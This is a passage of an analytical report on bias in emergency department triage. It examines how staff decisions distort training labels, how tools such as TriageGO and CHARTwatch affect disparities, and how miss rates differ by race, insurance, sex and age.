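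Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, compared where patients were first placed with where they ended their visit at an urban teaching hospital that divides its emergency department into areas by severity. Among the 51,959 patients who ended their visit in the high-severity area, Black patients had 47% higher odds than White patients of having started in a lower-severity area, and Hispanic patients had 27% higher odds. The differences appeared only for complaints that patients describe themselves, such as chest pain or breathlessness. Every patient with a stroke alert or a major heart attack went straight to the high-severity area because a protocol required it. The researchers also found no gap for fever, low blood pressure or confusion, but this evidence is weaker. For example,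 the comparison of first placements included only 638 confused patients, so the odds ratio for Black patients could have been anywhere from 0.44 to 2.54.

The amount of work doctors do is a less reliable check. *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) measured it in billing units that rise with tests and procedures, apparently at the same Boston hospital as the adult study. For five common complaints, Black and Hispanic patients got less urgent triage levels than White patients, and doctors did less work for them. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis at seven emergency departments in another Massachusetts hospital network. Black and Hispanic patients again tended to get less urgent levels, but doctors did more work for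 them in most comparisons. For chest pain, the average was 4.32 units for Black patients and 3.55 for White patients.

At the first hospital, either the doctors, like the nurses, probably did too little for Black patients, or the patients differed in ways the billing data don't include. Someone who measured need by doctors' work would instead conclude that the nurses in the first study had judged Black patients' need correctly, while those in the second had underestimated it.

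Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found almost identical raw rates of undertriage across 74,564 children's mental health visits: 8.1% for Hispanic children, 8.3% for Black children and 8.5% for White children. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children, according to a summary by ALiEM, an education site for emergency doctors. Adjustment usually shrinks a racial gap, but here it produced one, so equal raw rates don't show that a label is unbiased.

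### Other explanations for the gaps

Another possible explanation is that the groups were not equally ill. In the children's records, the odds ratio for Black children was 0.44 before any adjustment, 0.56 after adjustment for the child's background and medical history, and 0.77 after adding the complaint, vital signs, triage level and current diagnoses. Better records might bring it closer to 1. The adult study put every heart rate from 100 to 150 into a single category, so paired patients could have quite different heart rates. However, the adjustments again include the triage level, which may itself be biased.

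Joseph and colleagues raise a specific version of this explanation, that people with poor access to primary care bring more minor problems to the emergency department. If that fully explained the lower levels nurses give Black patients, those levels would be accurate. But at Kaiser and at the hospital that Peitzman and colleagues studied, Black patients turned out sicker than their levels implied more often than White patients did. Members of one health plan also made four fifths of the Kaiser visits, so differences in insurance are an unlikely explanation there.

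This reply isn't conclusive, because the undertriage rate among very ill patients is the nurses' miss rate and, like a model's miss rate, depends on how risk is distributed within each group. If a larger share of serious illness among Black patients starts with vague symptoms, nurses will miss a larger share of it even when they treat all patients alike. Comparing patients with the same complaint reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

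The pattern by vital signs is ambiguous for a similar reason. Coggan and colleagues interpret the wider gaps among children with normal readings as a sign of subconscious bias, because doctors have more discretion in those cases. But children with normal readings also differ most in ways the record doesn't capture. One result fits hidden differences in illness better than bias. Black children who lived near the hospital had higher odds of admission than similar White children, and only those who lived far away had lower odds. Families may travel a long way to a specialist hospital because their child has a complicated illness, and this may be more common among the White families.

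Patients also make some of the decisions. In the adult Boston data, about 13,000 of the 251,509 visits without an admission ended when the patient walked out, left before seeing a clinician or left against medical advice. An admission model is trained to treat all of these patients as not needing a bed. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which women, uninsured patients and Medicaid patients were more likely to leave against medical advice. Some of them may have left because of the cost, so it is wrong to assume that every departure was a free choice.

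Access to outpatient care could affect the label in the opposite direction. Doctors can more safely send patients home if they have a regular doctor who will see them soon. In the seven-department study, White patients were more likely than any other group to have a primary care doctor in the network, so doctors would be expected to admit Black patients more often than equally ill White patients. Uninsured patients presumably have the most trouble arranging follow-up, but the hospitals in the southeastern study admitted them least.

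Researchers can be sure that patients have equal need only by staging the cases. For *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed three versions of each of four triage cases, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly assigned each nurse one version of each case. Nurses undertriaged the White actors in 18% of cases, the Black actors in 22% and the Hispanic actors in 24%. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic actors than for White actors, but the confidence interval ran from 0.2% to 182% higher. The odds were 53% higher for Black actors than for White actors, but chance could explain that difference.

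This evidence is weak because only 191 of the 805 invited nurses took part, they knew they were assessing actors, and there were so few actors that one person's performance could shift the results. The estimates are in the same direction as those from the hospital records, though, and a larger version of the experiment would be more useful than another matched analysis of old visits.

Even if staff decisions explain the entire gap in admission rates, the gap doesn't show which group got the right care. Doctors may have admitted too few Black patients, too many White patients, or both. Unnecessary admissions are common enough that the admission rate for White patients is a doubtful standard.

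It is still possible to estimate how much label bias could hide. The best-known Boston admission model misses about 26% of admitted patients. The estimate assumes that it does so in every group, that the White admission rate is correct, and that the whole odds ratio of 0.74 reflects unfair decisions. Doctors would then have admitted about 83% of the Black patients who needed it, and the formula above gives a miss rate of about 39% among all Black patients who needed admission. If only half of the shortfall were unfair, the miss rate would be about 32%. These are upper estimates, because a real model would flag some of the patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. Even so, a hidden difference of 6 to 13 percentage points would be as large as many of the gaps that auditors look for.

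The case against using nurses' triage levels as a label is strongest for Black adults, because two studies with different measures found that nurses more often underestimated how urgently they needed care. Studies disagree about women and Hispanic patients. The evidence about admission decisions is less certain, because no study has followed up the patients doctors sent home and checked which of them needed admission.

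### Labels that depend less on staff

A developer who distrusts admission and triage decisions can choose another outcome, but each alternative has its own distortions. An auditor would do better to calculate miss rates against several of them, because a gap between groups that appears with every outcome is unlikely to come from the flaws of just one.

Death leaves the least room for discretion, but it is far too rare within a single department to compare groups reliably. The adult Boston data include 61 deaths in the emergency department. If these were spread across races in proportion to visits, about 14 would be Black patients, and missing one more of them would raise the group's miss rate by seven percentage points. Counting later deaths in hospital helps, but death also depends on treatment. A patient with sepsis whom the staff save counts as a survivor, so a model trained on deaths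 could learn to rate people whom hospitals treat well as low risk. Many patients who need a bed, such as those with a broken hip, are also in little immediate danger of dying.

**Intensive care** is more common, at 1.3% of the Kaiser visits, but it also depends on staff decisions and free beds. It is probably less biased than ordinary admission, because staff seem to treat patients more equally when the need is obvious. In the children's records, the racial gaps narrowed as vital signs worsened, and the researchers found no significant disparity in who got triage level 1. However, a model trained to predict intensive care is of little use for the much larger group of patients who need only a ward bed.

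The Kaiser approach uses critical treatments as the yardstick, including some that staff would rarely withhold, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. About 0.5% of patients had one of the most urgent interventions, and nurses had assigned 14% of those patients to triage level 3, 4 or 5. The wider list of treatments is less reliable because it includes some that depend on earlier decisions by staff. For example, the drug that most often revealed undertriage at level 3 was concentrated glucose, which staff can give for dangerously low blood sugar only if someone has measured the patient's blood sugar.

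Diagnoses have the same weakness. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, a follow-up to the Kaiser study, examines whether nurses correctly triaged patients with dangerous conditions. This measure is closer to what people mean by need, but it leaves out patients whose condition nobody diagnosed. Expert chart review can catch some of them, but it is slow, and reviewers see only what staff wrote down.

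Return visits are the one common label that concerns the patients doctors sent home. If doctors wrongly discharge more Black patients, more of them should come back and need admission. But patients without a regular doctor may come back for problems that others would take to a clinic, which would make discharge decisions look worse than they were. Patients who felt badly treated may stay home or go to another hospital, where most databases don't track them, and the decisions would then look better than they were. A return that ends in admission is stronger evidence of a wrong discharge than a return alone, although staff also decide whether to admit on the second visit.

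## The argument for judging a tool against the nurses it assists

A hospital that turns down a biased triage model still has to triage its patients, and nurses working without a model also underrate the urgency of some groups' conditions more than others. Some researchers therefore think a model should be judged by comparing triage with and without it to see whether the gaps between groups shrink, not only by its own errors.

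Hinson (2023), an emergency doctor at Johns Hopkins University, made this case with Scott Levin in the magazine *ACEP Now*. They accept that a model can learn bias from past records, but argue that the methods used to build it can also expose that bias. The nurse also sees the recommendation while she is still deciding, so it can change the patient's triage level. Sax, who led the Kaiser study of triage mistakes, suspects that giving triage staff better clinical data would reduce mistakes and could make their decisions more equitable, according to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*.

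Suppose a model would miss 30% of critically ill Black patients and 25% of critically ill White patients, while nurses alone miss 40% and 28%. The model fails a test of equal miss rates, but a hospital that rejects it for that reason leaves more critically ill patients waiting in both groups, especially Black patients. Nurses at Kaiser often undertriaged critically ill patients, so current practice isn't hard to improve on.

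This is a good argument for using an imperfect tool when the only alternative is leaving nurses unaided. Hospitals usually have other options, such as buying a different tool or writing more fixed rules like the stroke protocol at the hospital Peitzman and colleagues studied. A tool can beat unaided nurses and still be worse than either of these. The comparison also depends on a label, and a biased label would distort the results for both the nurses and the tool.

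### Why a tool's own errors don't settle the question

The miss rate with a tool in use depends on the nurses as well as the model. Let m be the nurses' miss rate without the tool, and c the share of those missed patients whom the tool would rate as urgent. Let a be the share of these correct recommendations that nurses accept. Finally, let d be the share of patients whom nurses would have rated correctly by themselves but downgrade on the tool's advice. Then

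miss rate with the tool = m(1 − ca) + (1 − m)d

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 critically ill patients. Nurses alone miss 20 in group A and 30 in group B. The tool would catch 12 of the 20 (60%) and 15 of the 30 (50%), so it catches a smaller share of the patients nurses miss in group B. The example assumes for now that d is zero.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Difference |
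|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Nurses accept every correct recommendation | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Nurses accept 9 of 12 in group A and 6 of 15 in group B | 11 | 24 | 13 |

In the second row, a tool that works less well for group B still narrows the gap, because group B had more missed patients for it to catch. In the third row, the same tool widens the gap, because nurses follow its advice less often for group B. An audit of the tool's recommendations would give the same result in both cases.

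Whether the gap shrinks can also depend on how researchers measure it. Between the first and second rows, the difference falls from ten patients to seven, but the ratio of group B's misses to group A's rises from 1.5 to almost 1.9. The difference seems the better measure here, since it counts patients. The miss rate should also fall, or at least not rise, in every group, because missing more patients in group A would shrink the gap too.

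A tool can lower the miss rate and still harm some patients. If the tool also persuaded nurses to downgrade ten group B patients whom they would otherwise have rated correctly, the 15 misses in the second row would become 25. That is still fewer than 30, but ten of those patients would have been better off without the tool.

### How TriageGO recommends a level

Hinson and Levin helped develop TriageGO, which Johns Hopkins began using in place of the ESI in 2017. It is now a commercial product. The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* identifies it as a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees each built from a random sample of past visits. Each tree sorts patients by a series of simple questions, such as whether the pulse is above a certain value, and the forest combines their answers into one estimate of risk.

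Levin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how the tool works. It uses a patient's age, sex, way of arriving, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems to estimate three risks:

- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
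- admission to the hospital

If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, TriageGO recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the risk of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level within seconds, along with a short explanation of which facts about the patient led to it. She can accept the recommendation or choose another level.

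Label bias matters more at levels 3 to 5, which depend on past admissions, than at levels 1 and 2, which depend on critical care and surgery, where staff have less discretion. If a hospital has admitted too few Black patients, TriageGO will tend to recommend level 4 for some Black patients who belong in level 3. A study that counts only critically ill patients would miss most of these errors, because most people who need a ward bed never need intensive care.

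The developers have a partial answer. Hinson told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that the Johns Hopkins model leaves out race and ethnicity so that it won't pick up biased patterns, but conceded that this may not be enough. For example, predictions could be less accurate for a group whose lists of medical problems are less complete. Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, found only a small effect of this kind. Hinson's team also compares accuracy across groups each time it deploys the tool, and found it equal at Johns Hopkins. Hinson didn't tell Brooks which measure of accuracy the team used, which matters because groups with equal AUROCs can have very different miss rates.

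### Results from three emergency departments

Yale New Haven Health introduced TriageGO at three emergency departments between May 2021 and April 2023. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) covered 174,648 visits and compared the 180 days before each site's start with the 180 days after. The share of critical-care patients whom triage identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, so the miss rate fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%.

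Levin and colleagues' counts for the same visits show that the tool didn't call more people urgent, which would have been the easiest way to catch more of these patients.

| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses put about 22,700 patients in levels 1 and 2 in each period, although the second had almost 8,000 more visits. This is better than other studies suggest. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage tools and modelled their possible effects. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but also 45 to 120 more false alarms.

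The biggest change was at the other end of the scale, where the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose by almost half. Hospitals often treat these patients in a separate fast-track area, which helps if they really are less ill. Hinson and Levin wrote that a similar shift at Johns Hopkins hadn't increased risk or length of stay for low-acuity patients. But a fairness study would have to check that claim for each group separately, because a patient wrongly moved from level 3 to level 4 could be worse off even while the detection of critical illness improves.

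Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) measured how sensitivity and specificity changed after the tool came into use in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper based on Yale data. Sensitivity for high-severity cases rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients, according to *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a blog post from AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certifications.

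If those figures are right, both groups gained, so the gap did not narrow at either group's expense. But the post is a poor source for such an important result, and it gives neither the starting rates nor confidence intervals. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how much of the gap closed. Black patients gained 5.3 points more, which would close the gap completely if they started 5.3 points behind, but only about half of it if they started ten points behind.

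Chance could also explain much of the difference. Ashour and colleagues use a rate of 2.5% for critical illness in their subgroup calculations, which would mean a little over 2,000 such patients at Yale in each period. If a quarter of them were Black, half were White, and sensitivity was around 80%, the margin of error on the 5.3 points would be about 6 points either way, so the gap may not have narrowed at all. The estimate would be more precise if "high-severity" covered more patients than critical care does. The overall improvement in detection, with a margin of about 2 points on the same assumptions, is much less likely to be due to chance.

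### What else could have narrowed the gap

Ashour and colleagues judged the equity study to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it had no comparison group and other changes over time could have affected the results. They also calculated that tools like TriageGO might reduce missed critical illness among some racial and ethnic minorities and patients with limited English. But those calculations rely heavily on the Yale results, so they aren't separate evidence. The team also warns against reading them as an observed reduction in inequity.

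This is a practical worry because a 180-day window covers about half a year, so the periods before and after fall in different seasons. At a site that started in May 2021, the earlier period runs back to November 2020 and includes the worst winter of the Covid pandemic. Patients with Covid pneumonia could look fairly well at triage and need intensive care later, which would have made them easy to miss. Black and Hispanic people were also hospitalized with Covid at higher rates than White people. When the wave passed, detection of critical illness could have improved most among Black patients even without a tool. The last site started in April 2023, so its earlier period also included winter and its later period included summer.

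Visits at Yale also rose by 9.6%, which Levin and colleagues link to shorter stays that freed space for more patients. But visits rose nationally as the pandemic receded, so some of the additional patients would probably have come anyway. If they were less ill than earlier patients, that alone would have lowered the share of patients in levels 1 and 2.

The researchers did adjust for some of these differences. For example, the median stay fell by 19 minutes, and after adjustment they attributed 15.6 minutes of this to the tool. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding may remain and that their financial estimates would be off to the same extent. The staggered start would allow a stronger test, because researchers could compare changes at the first department to use TriageGO with changes over the same months at the departments that had not yet started.

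A second concern is who did the analysis. The equity paper lists an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics for three of its seven authors, including Hinson and Levin. Beckman Coulter belongs to Danaher, which also owns Radiometer, the company that sells TriageGO. Two of the three led the data analysis, and Hinson wrote the first draft. Hinson and Levin are also entitled to royalties from the technology, as Levin and colleagues disclose. These ties don't make the results wrong, and it is normal for the people who build a tool to study it first. But Yale controls access to the patient records, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work.

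The sales material claims much more than the evidence supports. A page for a March 2025 webinar, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, advertised research to hospital managers as "proving" that the tool enhances both equity and efficiency. Hospitals also have reasons other than equity to buy it. Levin and colleagues calculate that a crowded department could pay up to $66 per visit for a tool that made it 5% more efficient and still break even. A hospital that buys TriageGO to shorten stays would have little financial reason to notice if the benefit for Black patients faded.

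A fairer triage level also doesn't guarantee a fairer wait. Between 2017 and 2020, before the tool arrived, Black, Hispanic, Spanish-speaking and Medicaid patients at Yale New Haven Hospital were more likely to have others jump ahead of them in the queue, according to Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines*. If staff still pass over some patients for others with the same triage level, a fairer level will help those patients less than it should.

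### Do nurses follow the advice equally for all patients?

A change in sensitivity after the tool's arrival reflects both the quality of its advice and the nurses' response to it. To separate the two, a hospital would have to record the recommended and final triage levels for every patient. It could then compare how often nurses rejected the advice for patients of different races with the same estimated risk. The hospital would need to count rejected upgrades and downgrades separately, because rejecting a recommended upgrade may leave a patient in danger, while rejecting a downgrade usually takes up some of the department's time.

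It wouldn't necessarily be fair for nurses to reject the tool's estimates equally often for every group. If the tool underestimates risk for one group, nurses who notice should overrule it more often for that group. The hospital would also have to check patients' outcomes to see whether the overrides were right.

It is uncertain how much nurses' judgement adds to a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month comparison at seven New York hospitals, in which more than 500 nurses and a model predicted admission for nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's didn't significantly improve accuracy. If that holds for triage, nurses' overrides of the model do little good on average, and overrides that favour one group could do harm. But predicting admission differs from spotting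 a patient who is about to collapse, where a nurse may see something in the patient's face or breathing that isn't in the record.

An experiment could hold the patient's condition constant. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a randomised study by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman, and made their decisions. They then saw advice from a tool based on GPT-4 and could revise those decisions. A similar design would work for triage nurses and TriageGO, but it would need more than two actors. A White man and a Black woman differ in both race and sex, so either could explain a difference in how staff responded.

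### CHARTwatch, a comparison from hospital wards

Researchers at a large teaching hospital in Toronto have come closer to separating these steps with a model called CHARTwatch. It covers patients already admitted to general medicine wards, so its results don't carry over directly to emergency triage. CHARTwatch regularly estimates each patient's risk of dying in hospital or moving to intensive care. After a high-risk alert, staff follow a set routine to reassess the patient and review the plan of care.

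The main evaluation had a comparison group, which the Yale equity study lacked. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Verma and colleagues studied 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that had no alerts. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on the wards without alerts from the change on the wards with them. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups of wards equally, such as a mild winter.

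In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) then compared the period when CHARTwatch was in use, from late 2020 to mid-2022, with an earlier one, leaving out patients admitted with Covid or influenza. They also calculated which of the earlier patients the model would have flagged, to compare the care of high-risk patients with and without an alert. They broke down the model's errors, the care patients received and their outcomes by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood.

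The model's sensitivity was similar across all these groups. Its specificity was lower for the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms. After the alerts began, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group and prescribed more antibiotics.

The share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. There was no significant change among other patients. The model's sensitivity and specificity were about the same for homeless patients as for everyone else, so an audit of its errors would not have revealed this difference.

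It is unclear whether the change was good. The alert routine calls for a conversation about the goals of care. Staff may previously have skipped that conversation with homeless patients, in which case the rise in code status orders would be a gain in equity. But these orders can also limit treatment, and counting them doesn't show what patients chose or how staff presented the choice. Finding out would require reading the notes or asking the patients.

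After adjustment for differences between the periods, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions, not counting patients in palliative care. Colacci and colleagues found no significant difference in this fall between groups, but that is weak evidence of equal benefit. At these rates, a group of 1,000 patients would have about 20 deaths, so the model could help one group considerably more than another without the difference reaching significance.

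The study also has no direct measure of race. The hospital didn't record it reliably, so Colacci and colleagues used the racial and newcomer make-up of each patient's neighbourhood instead, which may hide differences between Black and White patients in the same neighbourhood. They also had no data on how clinicians responded to individual alerts. They could show that care changed more for homeless patients, but not whether doctors and nurses acted on the same alert differently depending on who the patient was.

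## Which patients the models miss, by race, insurance, sex and age

A hospital that compares a tool with its nurses still needs to know which patients the tool misses. A group's miss rate is hard to interpret without its base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome. Even a calibrated model tends to miss a smaller share of these patients in a group with a higher base rate, and to give that group more false alarms. Many of the gaps researchers have measured between groups in emergency departments follow this pattern, so the group with the lowest miss rate is often the sickest or the one that waits longest.

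### Race

Wang and colleagues trained a waiting-time model on 70% of a Fort Worth hospital's level 3 visits from 2019 to 2021 and tested it on the other 30%, about 52,000 visits. The model predicted whether a patient would wait at least half an hour after triage for an examination room. Its inputs included race, sex, insurance, language, how crowded the department was and how the patient had arrived.

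A larger share of Hispanic patients waited that long (54%) than Black (47%) or White patients (44%). Among patients with long waits, the model missed 15% of Hispanic patients and 24% of Black and White patients. It also gave Hispanic patients more false alarms. Their higher base rate helps explain both differences. The model flagged about 63% of all Hispanic patients and 47% of all White patients.

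The model flagged more Hispanic patients, and so missed fewer, largely because patients like them had waited longer in the past. Wang and colleagues describe the low miss rate as better performance for this group, but accuracy was 75% in all three groups, and the low miss rate is no sign of good care. If the hospital closed the gap in waits and retrained the model, the miss rate for Hispanic patients would probably rise towards 24%, and an auditor who looked only at miss rates would report that the model had got worse for them.

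Wang and colleagues say the main purpose of such a model is to alert patients who face a long wait. Of every 100 Hispanic patients, about 46 would be correctly warned of a long wait, 8 would have a long wait without a warning, and 17 would be warned of a long wait but not have one. The figures for White patients would be about 33, 10 and 14. If false warnings lead some people to go home untreated, Hispanic patients could be worse off with the model despite their low miss rate.

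The race field seems to explain little of the gap. When the researchers recoded Hispanic patients as White and changed nothing else, the model's overall sensitivity went from 80% to 79%. If the change had raised Hispanic patients' miss rate from 15% to 24%, overall sensitivity would have fallen by about three points, because they had more than a third of the long waits. The strongest predictors were crowding and how patients arrived. Only 17% of patients who came by ambulance had a long wait, compared with 61% of those who came by private car, so a group that uses ambulances less will tend to get higher scores.

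The study's formal fairness tests are less useful than these raw rates. Wang and colleagues accepted any difference in sensitivity below ten percentage points, so the nine-point gap between Hispanic and White patients passed. Their version of the equalized odds ratio divides one difference by another, so it is unstable when both are small. The model failed this test for Black and White patients, even though their miss rates were the same and their false alarm rates were one point apart. The study also left out visits with no recorded wait, which probably include many patients who gave up before they reached a room.

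Racial gaps can be wider in admission models. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *FAIM* that sensitivity differed between racial groups by 25 percentage points in Boston and 26 in Singapore.

A wide gap can also pass an audit when the groups are small. *P-WIN deployment*, an evaluation of a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit, describes the model as fair across demographic groups because no difference was statistically significant. But the model missed 17% of these events in White patients and 43% in Black patients, with a confidence interval of 19% to 67% for Black patients. The true miss rates could be equal or very far apart, so it is a mistake to call the model fair on this evidence.

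### Insurance

Few studies of emergency department models report error rates by insurance, but the Fort Worth study does. In that study, 52% of uninsured patients and 46% of insured patients had a long wait. The model missed 17% of the uninsured patients with long waits and 23% of the insured ones. Its false alarm rate was 35% for uninsured patients and 26% for insured patients. Like Hispanic patients, uninsured patients were more likely to have a long wait and had a lower miss rate.

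Outside the emergency department, *P-WIN deployment* reports miss rates of 24% for children with private insurance and 29% for those on Medicaid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An admission model would probably miss uninsured patients more often than insured ones, the opposite of the waiting-time model. *The impact of payer status on hospital admissions*, a study of one safety-net hospital, found that uninsured patients were less likely to be admitted than insured patients with similar demographics and medical histories. Lin and colleagues found the same in the southeastern United States. A model trained on such records would tend to give uninsured patients lower scores and so miss more of those whom staff did admit. An audit based on admissions would also leave out any uninsured patients whom staff wrongly sent home.

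Comparing insured with uninsured patients can hide differences between types of insurance. At the safety-net hospital, patients with government insurance were more likely to be admitted than those with private insurance. The Fort Worth study puts both in one group, so a high miss rate for one could offset a low miss rate for the other.

Existing data should allow more audits, such as a comparison of the Boston admission models' miss rates by type of insurance. The Boston database records insurance only for admitted patients, but those are the only patients needed to calculate miss rates. False alarm rates can't be compared this way because they require data on patients who were not admitted.

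### Sex

In Fort Worth, 53% of women and 44% of men had a long wait. The model missed 18% of these women and 24% of these men. Its false alarm rate was 33% for women and 26% for men. Its precision was higher for women, at 74% compared with 69%, because a larger share of them had long waits.

In the Boston visits that Lett and colleagues selected, 35% of men's visits and 26% of women's ended in admission, so a model with one threshold for both sexes would probably miss a larger share of the women who are admitted. Liu and colleagues found that sensitivity differed between the sexes by about 7 percentage points in Boston and 1.5 in Singapore.

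Judging a model by its precision can make it look much worse for one sex even when its error rates are nearly equal for both. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, tested a triage model on about 9,000 ambulance records from a German emergency department. The model used ambulance crews' notes, vital signs and expert-written rules to predict a level on the Manchester scale, on which red is the most urgent. It missed 13% of the men in the red category and 15% of the women. Its precision for red was 27% for men and 16% for women.

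The false alarm rate was about 4% for both sexes, based on the published counts. But 1.8% of the men were red cases, compared with only 1.0% of the women, so the women had far fewer real emergencies for about the same number of false alarms. Doctors might therefore come to trust red flags less for women.

The choice of threshold can matter more than any of these differences. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) used 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals and trained a separate admission model for each sex. The men's model missed 54% of admissions and the women's missed 43%, although men were admitted at a higher rate.

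We can't infer from these figures how well one shared model would work for men and women. The researchers trained a separate model for each hospital. They tuned each one to maximise its AUROC, which ignores where the scores fall relative to a threshold, and then applied a threshold of 50%. The two hospitals had similar base rates (about 18% and 17%) and AUROCs (0.85 and 0.87), but one hospital's model missed 56% of admissions and the other's missed 18%.

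### Age

Base rates, and therefore error rates, differ more by age than by race, insurance or sex. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* (Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues, 2026) tested an admission model on about 47,000 adult visits to a Dutch hospital with two emergency sites. The model recalculated each patient's chance of admission every ten minutes for up to three hours and flagged the patient once that chance passed 50%. It couldn't withdraw a flag, which reduces misses but adds false alarms.

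The hospital admitted 16% of patients aged 18 to 27 and 60% of those aged 88 and over. The model missed 54% of admissions in the youngest group and 9% in the oldest. Its false alarm rate was 9% in the youngest group and 37% in the oldest. Patients under 48 accounted for 16% of all admissions but 40% of the missed ones.

The model's correct flags typically came 111 minutes before the doctor decided to admit the patient, a head start that missed patients would not get. This saving is only potential, because the researchers ran the model on old records and nobody acted on its flags.

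The age group for which the models perform best depends on the measure. Accuracy was highest for the youngest adults, at 84%, but a model that flagged none of them would have been just as accurate. Precision was highest for the oldest, at 78%, compared with 51% for the youngest. The AUROC tends to be lower for older patients. The review *Predicting Hospital Ward Admission from the Emergency Department* lists a 2018 Dutch study by Lucke and colleagues in which a model for patients under 70 had an AUROC of 0.86 and one for older patients had an AUROC of 0.77. Miss rates, however, are higher for younger patients. Neither pattern alone is evidence of unfair treatment, because many young patients who are admitted to a ward have a low risk on arrival.

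Measures of the scores themselves can also mislead when base rates differ. Dave and colleagues concluded that calibration was worst for patients aged 65 and over, citing a *log loss* of 0.57, against 0.24 for those aged 18 to 39. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so it is higher when outcomes are harder to guess. A model that gave every patient the average risk for their age group would have a log loss of about 0.62 for the older group and 0.28 for the younger one, so most of the difference comes from the base rates. Plotting predicted against observed risk in each age group would test calibration better.

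#### Children and the very old at triage

The German triage model missed 4 of the 18 children in the red category (22%), compared with 14% of all red patients. With so few cases, the true rate for children could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%. The model missed 2 of the 16 red patients over 85 (12%).

Without the expert rules, the model missed 13 of the 18 children in the red category and 55% of all patients in that category. Adding the rules sharply reduced both miss rates but caused many more false alarms.

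The orange category had more patients, including 129 children and 113 people over 85. The model failed to assign orange to 60% of these children and 56% of these older patients, compared with 47% of all orange patients. But it may have rated some of the missed patients red, which would mean faster care. This could have happened often, because the model rated about 510 patients red, while the label put only 124 in that category. The orange figures may therefore overstate how many patients the model would leave waiting too long.

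The labels are also unreliable. Roller and colleagues found on manual review that about 30% of the triage levels were wrong, and they say staff tend to rate children as too urgent. If a nurse wrongly put a child in red and the model correctly chose orange, the audit would count the prediction as a miss.

In *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout*, Yang and Mitr (2026) used only adult visits to train a model that predicts the ESI level from vital signs and the main complaint, then tested it on 5,581 visits by children. They measured its agreement with the nurses' levels using *weighted kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Large errors lower the score more than small ones. The model scored 0.64 for adults and 0.35 for children.

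Hiding the vital signs or the complaint in some training examples, to keep the model from relying too much on either, raised its score for children only from 0.33 to 0.35. This result doesn't show how many seriously ill children the model would miss. The model might rate many healthy babies as more urgent than they are, because a normal pulse for a baby would be alarming in an adult.

Part of the drop may also come from the change in hospitals rather than age. More than nine in ten of the adult visits came from the Boston hospital, while the children's visits came from the CDC's national survey. Age does seem to matter, though, because accuracy improved from infancy to adolescence, reaching 59% among those aged 13 to 17.

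Models built for children can also perform worse for the youngest patients. In *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, the model had an AUROC of 0.81 for all children under five but 0.63 for newborns.

Older patients don't always have the lowest miss rates. *Triage in major incidents* compared rules for sorting casualties after events such as bombings or train crashes. The existing rules had 6% to 15% lower sensitivity for older people than for adults aged 16 to 64, and a larger share of their flags were wrong for older people. Kemp, Alakare and colleagues (2022) note in *Effect of age adjustment on two triage methods* that the ESI is also less accurate for older adults than for young ones, so using it without a model wouldn't solve the problem.

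### Scotland's score for emergency admissions

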